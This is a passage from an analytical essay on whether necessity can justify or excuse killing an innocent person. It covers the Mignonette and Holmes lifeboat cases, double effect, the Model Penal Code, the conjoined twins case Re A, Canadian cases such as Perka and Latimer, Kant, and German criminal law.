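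Supporters of the law argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The Court answered that everyone's life and dignity have the same protection, regardless of how long the person has left to live. It added that officials could seldom be sure the passengers were beyond rescue. A pilots' association had told the judges that interceptor crews can learn little about what is happening inside a suspicious aircraft, and a cabin-crew organisation described unreliable communication and extreme time pressure. But the argument from dignity applies even to a victim who certainly has only minutes left. If it is sound, the *Mignonette* jury's finding that Parker would probably have died first did not strengthen the others' case for killing him.

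The Federal Constitutional Court also rejected other arguments. It dismissed as fiction the idea that passengers, by boarding, consent to being shot down, and it refused to regard them as part of the weapon. The state had a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it could use only constitutional means, and it owed the passengers protection too.

The judges saw no violation of dignity, however, in shooting down an aircraft that carried only the people who meant to crash it, because that holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do. They also left several questions open, including how criminal law should treat someone who shot down a passenger aircraft without legal authority. The ruling prevents parliament from declaring such a killing lawful beforehand, but it does not settle whether the minister or the pilot would deserve punishment.

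The claim that the state would use the passengers as a means is open to doubt, because destroying the aircraft would save people on the ground equally well if every seat were empty. Dudley and Stephens, by contrast, needed Parker's body for food. Some opponents of killing the innocent think this difference is decisive.

### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect, associated mainly with Catholic ethics, permits some acts that cause a foreseen death but never an intended killing of an innocent person. Lyons sets out four conditions, all of which an act must meet:

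- Apart from its bad effect, the act is unobjectionable.
- The bad effect does not cause the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify causing the bad one.
- The person does not intend the bad effect, either as an end or as a means.

The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby. The other bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. If the civilians survived, the first pilot would be relieved, but the second would have failed and might have to attack again. The doctrine may permit the first attack if the factory matters enough, but it always forbids the second.

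Lyons uses the doctrine to answer Glanville Williams, who had argued that anyone with an absolute objection to killing the innocent must be a pacifist, since modern war always kills children. Lyons replies that innocent people have an absolute right only against intentional killing, and a limited right against being killed as a side effect.

Dudley and Stephens have no defence on this account, because they killed Parker in order to eat him. Baron Huddleston had made a similar point during the case, noting that the boat could hold all four and that Parker endangered nobody. The case of an overloaded boat is different. Lyons imagines a version of *Holmes* in which the mate asks for three volunteers from the crew to leave a sinking longboat, gets none, and orders the more essential sailors to throw three crewmen overboard. The mate wants to lighten the boat and would be glad if the men found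 something to float on. Lyons would allow the order, partly because the crew owe the passengers protection. He would still condemn what Holmes actually did, because even if the passengers' deaths were unintended, saving the crew was not a good enough reason for sailors to cause them.

In some ways the doctrine is more permissive than a rule that counts lives. Lyons discusses a case in which an armed felon threatens to shoot a driver unless he keeps going along a narrow mountain road where two drunk men are lying. Lyons thinks the driver may arguably go on, killing two people to save himself, because he does not need them to die and they put themselves in the road. Many people who oppose the killing of Parker would find this hard to accept.

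Williams denied that the law should distinguish between intending a death and knowing it is certain to follow. The United States Supreme Court accepted the distinction in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), upholding New York's ban on assisted suicide. It contrasted doctors who help a patient to die with doctors who give pain relief that may hasten death. One of the judges in the English conjoined-twins case, *Re A*, also distinguished a foreseen death from the purpose of the surgery. These decisions show that courts can use the distinction, but not that it matters enough to decide whether a killing is permissible.

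Some philosophers object that a person may bitterly regret a death he causes as a means, just as he may regret one he causes as a side effect. Lyons answers that regret does not change the plan. The pilot who bombs civilians must direct his efforts towards killing them, and if they escape he must try again. His aims do differ from those of a pilot who kills civilians as a side effect, but it is less clear that the difference matters so much to the victims.

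The altered *Holmes* case also shows how much double effect depends on how the act is described. Throwing a man into freezing water far from shore is so close to killing him that calling it "lightening the boat" seems evasive. If that description is allowed, Dudley might say that he wanted only Parker's blood and flesh, and that the death was a regrettable result of taking them. A defender of double effect has to explain why the mate may separate his aim from the death while Dudley may not. The best available answer is that the mate needs nothing from the men once they are out of the boat, whereas Dudley's plan depends on what he does to Parker's body.

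### When everyone will otherwise die

The most troubling objection to the strict view is that it may require everyone to die, which is how Simpson read the *Mignonette* judgment. If all four men will starve unless one is killed, the prohibition seems to help no one, since even the victim would die anyway.

Part of the answer is that the rule forbids only one means of survival, killing an innocent person. The men could still fish, catch rain, watch for a ship, and eat anyone who died naturally. But if the jury was right that only a killing gave them an appreciable chance of surviving, waiting for Parker to die would probably have taken too long.

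Double effect can allow a few people to lighten a sinking boat, provided that their reasons are good enough and they do not aim at anyone's death, but it cannot justify a starving crew in killing someone for food.

In that case a defender of the strict view has to accept the worse outcome. They can argue that if Dudley cuts Parker's throat, he is responsible for the death in a way that none of the men would be if they all starved. The rule also protects each of them while they are still alive. Parker could lie helpless in the bottom of the boat, the weakest and closest to death, and still keep his claim not to be killed by the others. A permission to kill would remove that protection just when he could no longer defend himself.

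This is a serious reason, but it is weakest when killing the victim would shorten his life by only a few hours and let everyone else live out theirs. Someone who still opposes killing Parker must think that his claim not to be killed outweighs the lives of all the others, even when he would soon die anyway.

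## The view that killing can be justified as the lesser evil

Some writers think that Parker's claim not to be killed could give way if everyone in the boat would otherwise die. Glanville Williams made the utilitarian case for the sailors, writing that their act was meant to "result in a net saving of lives". Lyons reports that Williams also thought Coleridge's examples of noble self-sacrifice were irrelevant, because Dudley and Stephens would not have died for anybody by starving. Williams suggested that if the examples proved anything, it was that Parker, who was likely to die first, should have offered himself.

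People can support lesser-evil justification without being utilitarians. They can agree that Parker kept his right not to be killed, but hold that saving enough lives overrides it. The best-known legal version of the idea is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code (1962).

### Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code

Under the section, conduct that would otherwise be a crime is justifiable if it meets four conditions:

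- The defendant believes that the conduct is necessary to avoid a harm or evil to himself or someone else.
- That harm is greater than the one the law defining the offence aims to prevent.
- No other legal provision deals with the specific situation.
- The legislature has not plainly shown that it meant to exclude the justification.

The drafters' commentary, which Lyons sets out at length, explains the conditions. A pharmacist who sells a drug without a prescription, unaware that the customer will die without it, has no defence, because he did not act to prevent the death. The defendant must believe that breaking the law is necessary, not merely that it might help. His belief may be mistaken, so the Code is more generous than Baldwin's direction in *Holmes* that the danger had to be real. If he was careless in reaching the belief, he loses the defence only to crimes that require no more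 than carelessness. A sailor who recklessly concluded that no ship would come might therefore escape a murder conviction but still be guilty of a lesser homicide.

The court or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm is greater, so a man who sincerely values his own finances above a stranger's life has no defence if he kills to protect them. The harm avoided must also be greater than the harm caused. If a swimmer saves himself by pushing another man off a plank, his defence fails because he has taken one life to save one.

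The drafters considered whether to exclude homicide from the defence and decided that this would be "particularly unfortunate", because a killing may serve the very value that the law of homicide protects. In one of their two examples, somebody breaches a dike to save a town from a flood, and the water drowns the people on a farm. In the other, a mountaineer is roped to a companion who has fallen over a precipice. He holds on as long as he can and then cuts the rope. The fallen climber was about to die anyway and would have pulled the other man down with him, whereas the people on the farm might have been safe if nobody had opened the dike. In both cases, the commentary counts every life equally and justifies the act that saves more lives, whether the danger comes from nature or from a human threat. If a gunman orders someone to kill one hostage or see ten die, that person could therefore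 have a defence under the Code that *Howe* denies in England.

The commentary adds a qualification, that most people probably accept a net saving of lives "if the choice among lives to be saved is not unfair". The jury's findings suggest that Dudley honestly believed a killing was necessary, and killing one person to save three is a net saving. But he chose the person least able to resist, without asking him, so he might well have failed the fairness condition.

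American legislatures have been much more cautious than the drafters. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states had refused to enact a general necessity defence, and that the states with one had restricted it heavily. He calls the Code's version bad law almost everywhere. Judges in real cases have been cautious too. According to *Homicide by Necessity* (2013), they have doubted that intentionally killing innocent people benefits society even when it saves lives, partly because lives are hard to quantify.

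Some of the restrictions concern the size of the gain. Tiffany and Anderson (1975), in *Legislating the Necessity Defense in Criminal Law*, compared the new state codes and drafts. The older common law had required only that the harm done be "not disproportionate" to the harm avoided. The Code requires the harm avoided to be greater, and several states' codes or drafts required it to *clearly* outweigh the harm done. New York also required an emergency and an imminent injury. Tiffany and Anderson preferred the Code. They argued that imminence matters because it bears on how likely the harm is and whether it can be prevented another way, but that how soon the harm will occur doesn't settle either question by itself. On this view, a starving crew need not wait until their last hour if they can show that nothing will change before then.

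### Expected survivors in a boat of four

When rescue is uncertain, counting lives means comparing the expected number of survivors. Suppose four people are starving in a boat. If they kill one, the other three have an 80 per cent chance of living until a ship finds them, so the expected number of survivors is 3 × 0.8, or 2.4. If they kill nobody, there is some probability *p* that a ship will rescue all four, and otherwise all four will die, so the expected number is 4*p*. Killing one gives the higher figure only if *p* is below 60 per cent.

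The threshold depends on how likely the killing is to save the other three. If it gives them only a 50 per cent chance, the expected number of survivors falls to 1.5, and killing is better than waiting only if *p* is below 37.5 per cent. The *Mignonette* jury found no appreciable chance of saving anyone without a killing, so *p* was close to zero and Dudley's choice was better by a wide margin on this calculation. However, the men in the boat had to guess both probabilities, and the three who expected to survive the killing had a strong reason to underestimate the chance of a ship.

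Uncertainty alone need not defeat a plea of necessity, though the lesser-evil calculation has other gaps. The commentary on Hawaii's version of the Code, published by the Hawaii State Legislature, points out that nobody can guarantee that a raised knife will come down, and that a defence requiring certainty would never apply.

This calculation assumes that waiting ends with everyone rescued or everyone dead. In a real boat, the weakest person may die naturally, and the others can then survive by eating the body. Suppose waiting gives a 30 per cent chance that all four are rescued and a further 40 per cent chance that one dies and the other three are rescued. The expected number of survivors is then 1.2 plus 1.2, or 2.4, which is the same as for killing, even though the chance of saving all four is only half the original threshold.

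The calculation also leaves out the choice to wait a little longer, which can be better than killing now even when killing now is better than waiting indefinitely. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a ship will come tomorrow and find all four alive. If it does not come, they can still kill someone, though by then the chance that each of the other three survives will have dropped from 80 to 75 per cent. Waiting a day yields 0.8 expected survivors from the first possibility and 1.8 from the second, or 2.6 in all, compared with 2.4 from killing now.

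The expected number of survivors also doesn't show who bears the risk. In a fair lottery, each person has a three-in-four chance of escaping selection and then an 80 per cent chance of rescue, or 60 per cent overall. If everyone's chance of surviving by waiting is lower than that, the lottery improves every person's prospects. Picking Parker outright yields the same 2.4 expected survivors, so someone who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer the lottery, even though picking him raises the other men's chances to 80 per cent and reduces his to zero.

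### Why a net gain is not enough

If waiting gives all four a 50 per cent chance, killing one raises the expected number of survivors from 2 to 2.4. Most philosophers who accept lesser-evil justifications would still forbid the killing because they require a larger gain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence, Helen Frowe and her co-author attribute this requirement to the right that the victim keeps. If killing were permitted whenever it slightly raised the expected number of survivors, that right would have almost no weight, since people could kill in exactly the cases where they would have killed if the right had never existed.

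Requiring a large gain also leaves a margin for error. An expected gain of only 0.4 of a life disappears if the crew have slightly misjudged the chance of rescue, but the victim's death is certain.

Killing one person does not always seem justified, even when it saves several others. In *The Necessity Defense*, Teuber describes a doctor who kills a woman at her annual check-up and uses her organs to save five patients. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost is the same as in the trolley case, where many people would allow a bystander to divert the trolley, and better than in the *Mignonette*. Anyone who rejects the transplant but accepts diverting the trolley must think that something besides numbers matters, perhaps whether the killer redirects an existing threat or uses the victim's body.

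It is also hard to say how large the gain must be to justify killing. If killing one person becomes permissible only when it saves at least ten, the victim has a right not to be killed to save nine people but loses it when a tenth is in danger. A defender can reply that the law often has to draw lines through gradual differences, as with speed limits and the age of criminal responsibility. That answers the objection that the line is arbitrary, but it gives a jury no guidance on where to draw it.

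The comparison changes again if the victim will soon die anyway. The workman on the side-track loses the rest of a normal life, but a man about to starve loses only days or hours. If the harm is measured by the length of life lost, the disparity in a lifeboat may be much greater than five to one. Opponents such as the judges in the hijacked-aircraft case refuse to discount a life in this way. Supporters of a lesser-evil defence generally find the killing of a doomed victim easiest to justify, and the leading English decision on their side involved such a victim.

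### Re A: the conjoined twins

*In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), a Court of Appeal case, concerned twins whom the judges called Jodie and Mary. They were born in Manchester on 8 August 2000 to Roman Catholic parents from the Maltese island of Gozo. They were joined at the pelvis and lay end to end, with a single torso between their heads. Each had her own brain, heart, lungs, liver and kidneys, and the only organ they shared was a bladder. But Mary's brain was severely underdeveloped, her enlarged heart pumped very little blood, and she had virtually no working lung tissue. She lived because Jodie's aorta fed into hers, so Jodie's heart supplied them both. If Mary had been born alone, the doctors could not have resuscitated her.

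A cardiologist compared the strain on Jodie's heart to that of suddenly having to pump blood round a ten-foot body. He thought her heart would probably fail within three to six months, and that both twins would then die. Specialists from Great Ormond Street Hospital thought the twins might survive for many months or even a few years, but not in the long term. Surgeons were confident that they could separate the twins and give Jodie a worthwhile life, but they would have to cut the shared artery, and Mary would die within minutes. They hoped to operate when the twins were about three months old. Trotter notes in *Necessity and Death* that Jodie's chances would be much worse if they waited for an emergency.

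The parents could not consent to killing one daughter to save the other, and the hospital asked a court to declare the operation lawful. The first judge did so, reasoning that the surgeons would merely withdraw Mary's blood supply, as doctors may withdraw artificial feeding. The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning because cutting an artery is a positive act, but it upheld his decision on 22 September.

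Under English law, a person who knows that his act is virtually certain to kill someone normally intends the death, even if he does not want it. Two of the three judges, Ward and Brooke, accepted that this rule applied to the surgeons, who would therefore commit murder unless they had a justification. Ward held that the doctors' conflicting duties to the two girls allowed them to choose the lesser evil. He also compared the operation to defending Jodie against a threat. The third judge, Robert Walker, held that Mary's death was not the purpose of the surgery and that separation was in her interests too, since it would give her bodily integrity.

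Only Brooke relied mainly on a general defence of necessity. Brooke, in *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case*, recalls that the court consulted senior judges in Canada, Australia and South Africa, none of whom could think of a comparable case. He took three conditions from the Victorian judge Sir James Stephen:

- The act is needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil.
- It goes no further than is reasonably necessary for that purpose.
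- The evil it inflicts is not disproportionate to the evil it avoids.

The last condition is looser than the Model Penal Code's, which requires the evil avoided to be greater. Brooke thought the surgery met all three conditions. For the last, he relied on family law, under which he thought Jodie's interests clearly took priority over Mary's.

Brooke then had to explain why *Dudley and Stephens* did not rule out the defence. Coleridge had asked who could judge such a necessity and how anyone could compare the value of lives. Brooke replied that nobody had to select Mary, because her useless heart and lungs had "self-designated" her for an early death. Coleridge had also feared a complete separation of law from morality. Brooke answered that some people sincerely believed the operation was immoral, while others, equally sincere, believed it was immoral to let Jodie die. He said the court could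 not choose between these philosophies, but he concluded from the disagreement that allowing the operation would not separate law from morality.

The second answer would also apply to Dudley and Stephens, because the public largely sided with them in 1884 and morality was divided about their case too. The first answer contains a better point than the word "self-designated" suggests. Surgery could save only Jodie, so the doctors did not have to choose a victim. Waiting for Mary to die naturally would also have been useless or very dangerous for Jodie, whereas the sailors could have eaten Parker if he had died before them. The people who decided that Mary should die had nothing to gain from her death and heard argument from all sides first.

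Ward wanted to keep the ruling narrow. In a passage reproduced by the Global Health and Human Rights Database, he denied that it would let a doctor kill a patient merely because the patient could not survive. It applied only where one person could not be saved without causing the death of another whose continued existence endangered the first. Jodie could also live independently, and no treatment would ever have enabled Mary to do so. A lifeboat passenger does not fit this description unless his mere presence is sinking the boat, and even then, unlike Mary, he could usually live independently on land.

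The decision's authority is also limited because the judges reached the same result through different reasoning and in a hurry, and the parents did not appeal to the House of Lords. Brooke himself compares the case to an unfinished symphony. University Hospital Southampton's *Separating conjoined twins* reports that academic lawyers doubt whether judges or clinicians can confidently give one twin's welfare priority over the other's, or override parents when the considerations are so finely balanced.

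Four months after *Re A*, in *Latimer*, the Supreme Court of Canada was more sceptical of necessity as a defence to homicide. Robert Latimer had killed his severely disabled daughter to end her pain. The judges held that killing her was completely disproportionate to the suffering he wanted to prevent, since her condition did not threaten her life. They left open whether any homicide could be proportionate, but found it hard to imagine one that would be. Trotter thinks this overstates the point, because one can at least imagine sacrificing one person to save many children. He still prefers the Canadian approach and would exclude intentional killing from the defence altogether, partly because Canadian law already denies duress as a defence to murder.

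The surgeons operated in early November. They tried to keep Mary alive after cutting the artery, but she died very quickly. Jodie went home the following June, and at 14 she was well and hoping to become a doctor. Her mother said she was glad the judges had made the decision, because she and her husband had not had to say yes to killing Mary.

### The ladder at Zeebrugge and Tamblyn's rule

In his judgment Brooke also discussed an incident that led to no prosecution. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, dozens of people in danger of drowning had only one way out, a rope ladder. A young man on it was frozen with fear and could not move up or down. After ten minutes an army corporal told others to push him off. They did, and he presumably died. Many of the people below then climbed to safety.

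The Model Penal Code would very probably justify his order. He believed it was necessary, it saved many lives with the loss of one, and he chose the man because of where the man was standing rather than because he was weak. The man would probably also have drowned if everyone had stayed where they were. But the absence of a prosecution is weak evidence that English law would also justify the order, since prosecutors may decline to charge someone out of sympathy or for lack of proof.

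Tamblyn (2015), in *Necessity and Murder*, proposes a rule that would allow the push but still find Dudley guilty. It applies when two or more people are virtually certain to die soon, together and from the same cause, and killing one particular member of the group is the only way to save any of the others. The killing would then be lawful, whether or not the killer belongs to the group. His reason is that saving some lives is better than losing them all.

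The rule fits the man on the ladder, because removing anyone else would not have cleared it. It also fits Mary, although her death might have been months away. Tamblyn would relax the imminence requirement when people must act now or lose their only chance. The rule also fits a real mountaineering case, in which Joe Simpson fell over a cliff while roped to Simon Yates, who held him for about an hour and then cut the rope to avoid being dragged down. Both men survived, but under it Yates would have had a defence if Simpson had died.

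Tamblyn distinguishes these cases from killing under duress. A man who kills a stranger because a gunman threatens him moves the danger from himself to somebody who was safe. Tamblyn's rule applies only when the victim already faces the same death as everyone else. It would therefore not let anyone breach the Code's dike if the people on the farm were safe, or let a hospital force a person with a rare blood type to donate. It also spares judges from weighing social goods against one another. Tamblyn doubts that courts can do this, and cites defendants who pleaded necessity after damaging a military base to hinder the Iraq war and after uprooting genetically modified crops.

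On the *Mignonette*, the death of any one of the four would have fed the other three, so Tamblyn's rule gives Dudley no defence. Tamblyn argues that the law should not protect whoever happens to be "strongest or sneakiest". The defence would also be hard to establish on the facts, because the jury found only that the men would probably have died, which is less than virtual certainty.

The justification also fails in Holmes. Everyone in the longboat shared the same danger, so the crew did not transfer a risk to an outsider. But they could have lightened the boat by throwing out any of many people, including sailors they did not need for the oars, so Askin's death was not the only solution. It is also unclear whether the boat was about to sink. Lyons notes from the law report that it stayed afloat even though Askin struggled violently as the men forced him out.

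The rule thus produces the accepted verdict in both lifeboats, but its requirement of a unique victim gives strange results in another of Teuber's examples. A traveller in the Amazon meets a captain who is about to have ten villagers shot. The captain offers to free nine if the traveller kills one. If the traveller may choose any of them, Tamblyn's rule forbids him to shoot, and all ten die. If the captain insists on a particular villager, the rule lets the traveller shoot and save nine. The difference matters for fairness, since a traveller who cannot choose the victim cannot pick on the weakest. But that seems a poor reason for letting nine more people die, especially when the group could select someone fairly.

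Tamblyn recognises the difficulty and sketches a bolder version that would treat *Dudley and Stephens* as wrongly decided. It would allow the defence, as a last resort, even if several different killings would have saved lives and there was no fair way to choose between them. Luck and strength could then decide who lives. He does not think the law needs to go so far. His narrower rule is safer for courts, but it leaves people in the ordinary lifeboat case, where killing any one of them would save the rest, with no lawful way to save themselves.

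### Danger that the defendant created

A person who caused the emergency is in a weaker position to plead that he chose the lesser evil. In *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, DeGirolami (2009) adapts a Massachusetts appeal that he argued for the prosecution. Joe and Jane come home drunk, and Jane ends up with a badly bleeding head wound. She says Joe stabbed her with a broken bottle, while he says he bumped into her and she fell against a table. They cannot find a phone and the neighbours are no help, so Joe drives her to hospital while drunk. He is charged with assault and drunk driving, and pleads necessity to the drunk driving charge.

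Many American states would refuse the defence if Joe was at all to blame for the wound. The Model Penal Code takes a middle course, under which someone who recklessly or negligently brought about the emergency loses the defence only to crimes for which recklessness or negligence is enough. The Code does not mention people who create the danger on purpose, but DeGirolami thinks it would be absurd to treat them better than careless people, and reads the Code as denying them the defence to intentional crimes as well.

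Suppose a captain recklessly went to sea without enough water and later killed one passenger in the lifeboat to save the rest. Under the Code's rule, he could still plead necessity as a defence to murder, but not to a homicide offence that requires only recklessness.

The legal scholar Paul Robinson thinks that a defendant's earlier fault should almost never bar the defence. He argues that society still wants someone who started a forest fire to cut a firebreak and save the town. DeGirolami replies that a court that finds an act justified tells the defendant he did nothing wrong, and that it cannot fairly say so while ignoring the crime that made his act necessary. He proposes a presumption against anyone whose intentional or reckless crime directly caused the emergency. The defendant could rebut it with evidence that he committed no such crime, that it did not directly cause the danger,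 or that the evil he avoided clearly and substantially outweighed the one he chose.

This compromise would probably help a captain who had saved many lives, but it treats as one two acts that a court can judge separately. Teuber describes a man who speeds through town until his brakes fail and he loses control. The car is heading for twenty nursery-school children and their teachers, and he swerves into a bookshop, killing a shop assistant. Teuber expects a court to accept necessity for the swerve and convict the driver of manslaughter for the reckless driving that led to it. The same approach would work better for the captain's case. If he and an innocent deckhand had carried out the killing together, it would be odd to call it the lesser evil for one of them and not for the other. A court could judge the killing by the same standard for both men and punish the captain for sailing without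 enough water.

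## The view that necessity excuses the killer but does not justify the killing

Someone can agree with Coleridge that killing Parker was wrong and still think the court should have acquitted the men who did it. On this view, the state cannot fairly punish a starving sailor for killing to survive, even though he has no right to kill and his victim keeps every claim against him, including, on most accounts, the right to fight back.

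Coleridge rejected necessity both as a justification and as an excuse, but most of his arguments apply only to justification. A court can excuse Dudley without deciding whose life was worth more. Hale's maxim that a man ought to die rather than kill an innocent person also applies only to justification. Joshua Dressler, a criminal-law scholar quoted in *Moral Excuse to the Pacifist's Rescue* (Hereth, 2023), observes that Blackstone's version states what people ought to do but leaves open whether to excuse those who fail to do it.

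### Kant's shipwrecked man

Writers in the natural law tradition had argued for a right of necessity, a right to kill an innocent person in an emergency. Kant rejected it in *The Science of Right*. His example was a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. The victim has done him no wrong, so this is not self-defence, and Kant held that no emergency can make a wrong act lawful.

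Kant held, however, that no criminal law could punish the act with death, because the threat could not deter the man in the water. He faces certain death now if he obeys the law, and at worst an uncertain death later, by order of a court, if he disobeys, so his fear of drowning will be stronger than his fear of punishment. Kant concluded that the man is unpunishable but not innocent, and accused lawyers of confusing the two.

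*Kant and the Supposed Right of Necessity* (2026), a book on this passage, calls the argument "curious". Kant is known for holding that courts should punish the guilty because they deserve it, yet here he spares a guilty man because the threat of punishment would not deter him. His conclusion is also not quite an excuse in the modern sense, because an excuse removes blame as well as punishment.

The argument also assumes that death is certain. The *Mignonette* jury found only that the men would probably have died, and a man who sees some chance of rescue might still be deterred by the prospect of hanging. After 1884, British and American crews stopped admitting to such killings, probably because of the law, but nobody can tell whether the law also affected what they did in the boats.

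A better reason to spare the killer is that he had no realistic choice, whatever the effect on other people. The Supreme Court of Canada based its defence of necessity on that idea.

### Perka and moral involuntariness

The Supreme Court of Canada considered necessity in *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), a drug-smuggling case that involved no killing. A ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed mechanical trouble in bad weather, made for the Canadian coast and ran aground. The captain feared it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. Prosecutors charged the smugglers with importing the drug and possessing it for trafficking. The smugglers pleaded necessity, saying they had never planned to bring the drug into Canada.

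A jury acquitted the crew, but the British Columbia Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the judge had stopped the prosecution from calling reply evidence about the ship's condition. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order. It added that the judge should have told the jury to consider whether the crew had a reasonable legal alternative. The smuggling did not bar the defence, since an excuse concerns the pressure on people when they act.

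Justice Dickson, writing for four of the five judges, refused to treat necessity as a justification because he thought this would mean weighing the benefits of obeying the law against the benefits of breaking it. In his view, Parliament had already listed the situations in which a person may do what would otherwise be a crime, and judges who added to the list would be second-guessing its policies. He also thought that no legal system could let people disobey a law because they believed it conflicted with a higher value. In a passage that Trotter reproduces, he feared that such a doctrine would become "the last resort of scoundrels".

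An excuse avoided these problems because the act remained wrong. Dickson gave the example of a lost mountaineer who breaks into a cabin to avoid freezing. He could physically stay outside, but normal human instincts compel him to go in. Dickson called such conduct morally involuntary. He judged this by how much pressure society normally expects people to resist, so it is not enough that the accused felt unable to resist.

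Dickson set three conditions. The danger must be so pressing that it would be unreasonable to advise waiting, there must be no reasonable legal way out, and the harm inflicted must be less than the harm avoided. Once the accused has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Donald Galloway, in *Necessity as a Justification*, argues that this account mistakes a moral judgment for a psychological one. People can master their instincts, so calling an act instinctive does not show that it was blameless. We acquit the mountaineer because we do not think he should have resisted the urge to save himself. Galloway also imagines a mountaineer who is safe but breaks in to get help for someone else. Most people would say that this man acted well, but the account implies that he deserves no praise if instinct compelled him and has no excuse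 if it did not.

The proportionality condition is also hard to fit into an excuse, because it compares outcomes and has little to do with what the person could bear. Dickson wanted it to deny the defence to someone who blows up a city to avoid a broken finger. Galloway asks about a person who suffers excruciating pain until he agrees to destroy the city. The city matters more than his pain, so he has no defence under Dickson's rule, even if nobody could have held out longer.

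Galloway would therefore restore necessity as a justification that lets people give their own interests extra weight. His argument is convincing for the mountaineer, who did nothing anyone would want him to regret. It is less convincing for Dudley, because people can be reluctant to punish him without thinking he acted well.

### Latimer and proportionality

In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada applied Dickson's conditions to Robert Latimer's killing of his 12-year-old daughter, Tracy. She had severe cerebral palsy and five or six seizures a day, and she seemed to be in a great deal of pain. When doctors proposed another operation, Latimer seated her in his truck and piped exhaust fumes into the cab.

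The judges held that the killing was disproportionate and that the other two conditions for necessity were not arguable. Neither Tracy's illness nor the operation put her life in immediate danger. Latimer could have accepted a feeding tube, which might have allowed stronger pain relief, or relied on a group home where she had stayed.

Under the Court's restated test, a mistaken belief about the danger or the alternatives can support the defence if it was reasonable for someone in the accused's situation. Proportionality, however, depends on the community's values, not on what the accused thought. The Court also relaxed Dickson's third condition, so that the harm avoided must be comparable in gravity to the harm inflicted but no longer has to be greater.

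This change matters a good deal for the lifeboat cases. The Supreme Court of Canada said that in a homicide case the harm avoided would at least have to be seriously comparable to death. For a starving or drowning man, the harm avoided is death. A swimmer who pushes another off a plank to save himself takes one life and saves one, so he seems to pass the Canadian test, although he would fail the Model Penal Code's. A court would need some other reason to deny him the defence, such as a rule against trading one innocent life for another.

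A rule that denies the excuse in murder cases became harder to defend in 2001, when the Supreme Court of Canada gave moral involuntariness constitutional protection in *R. v. Ruzic*. If it is unjust to punish people who had no realistic choice, it is not obvious why a murder charge should make it just.

### The two German defences

German law provides for both a justification and an excuse. Under section 34 of the *German Criminal Code* (1998), an act is lawful if it averts an imminent danger that nothing else could avert, and if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. The act must also be an appropriate means of averting the danger. The section covers dangers to property and honour as well as life, and anyone may act to protect anyone else.

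Section 35 of the German Criminal Code excuses some acts that remain unlawful. A person acts without guilt if he commits such an act to avert an imminent danger to life, limb or liberty that nothing else could avert. The danger must threaten him, a relative or someone close to him. The harm he prevents need not be greater than the harm he causes. But he loses the excuse if he could be expected to accept the danger, for instance because he caused it or had a special legal duty to face it.

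According to *Duress by threats in German law*, the source of the danger makes no difference to a plea of necessity in Germany, although lawyers dispute how to classify cases of threats. Section 35 can therefore cover a person who kills because of a death threat. Under *Howe*, that person would have no defence in England.

Dudley's defence would fail under section 34 of the German Criminal Code, which requires the interest protected to substantially outweigh the interest harmed. German lawyers generally refuse to add lives together, so saving three would not justify killing one. They also generally refuse to count a life for less because it is nearly over. The Federal Constitutional Court took the same position in its ruling on shooting down hijacked aircraft.

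Dudley would do better under section 35. His life was in danger, and the jury found no appreciable chance of survival without a killing. The main doubt is whether a captain must accept the dangers of the sea for the sake of his crew, and whether that duty extends to almost certain death. Stephens was not the captain, so his claim is somewhat stronger. The swimmer who pushes a stranger off a plank has the clearest case, because he owes the stranger no special duty. His act would be unlawful, but he would go free, much as Kant thought he should.

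### Deliberation in the boat

Dudley and Stephens discussed killing Parker beforehand and agreed to wait until morning, so the killing does not look like an act of overpowering instinct. Brooks, who was also starving, refused to agree to it. The delay counts heavily against Dudley and Stephens under Dickson's first condition, because men who could wait overnight were not yet under pressure that made waiting unreasonable.

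An excuse does not have to rest on panic. Dressler thinks that duress excuses people who lack a fair opportunity to obey the law. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that when morality demands something extraordinarily hard, failing to do it may not show a blameworthy disregard for others. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher whom Hereth cites, accepts that some people would resist a threat that others call irresistible. He infers that those who give in are responsible for what they do, but not that they are culpable.

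These accounts can excuse someone who has thought carefully. Discussing their situation for two days did not give the starving men a fair chance to survive lawfully, but it did give them time to treat the victim fairly. Even if nobody could expect them to starve, they could perhaps be expected to share the risk of being killed. The fact that they put all of it on a sick boy is a better reason to refuse them an excuse than their calmness.

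### Doctors and officials

An excuse is of little use to people who want to know in advance whether they may cause a death. In *Re A*, the hospital asked whether it would be lawful to separate the twins. A judge could hardly reply that the operation would be wrong but the surgeons would be excused. Section 35 would not help the surgeons either, because they were in no danger themselves and were not related to either girl. A minister deciding whether to shoot down a hijacked aircraft would usually be in the same position.

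Article 18 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) extends its excuse to people who save strangers, but a surgeon still cannot use it to decide whether to operate. Justice Wilson, writing separately in *Perka*, agreed that necessity should usually be an excuse but thought it could sometimes be a justification. Trotter notes that Ward found her opinion persuasive in *Re A*, when he held that the doctors' duties to the two girls conflicted.

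Necessity therefore cannot be only an excuse. The excuse view can still be right about lifeboats, where the sailors have no court to consult and are about to die. Its supporters may also be glad that under it nobody has permission in advance to kill.

### Conviction followed by mercy

The Crown's mercy to Dudley and Stephens resembles an excuse in one respect, because the law condemned the killing but the state did not carry out the full penalty. Coleridge had admitted that judges set standards they cannot reach. If he doubted that he would have done better in the boat, his doubt is a reason to excuse the men as well as to show them mercy.

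But a defendant who meets the conditions of an excuse is entitled to an acquittal. Dudley and Stephens remained convicted murderers and went to prison, and they escaped execution only because the Crown spared them, which it was not obliged to do.

*Latimer* shows how little a court can do when the law leaves leniency to the government. The minimum sentence was life in prison with no parole for ten years, but the jurors recommended parole eligibility after one year, and the trial judge sentenced Latimer to a year in prison and a year on probation. The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal restored the minimum. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed and said that mercy was a matter for the executive.

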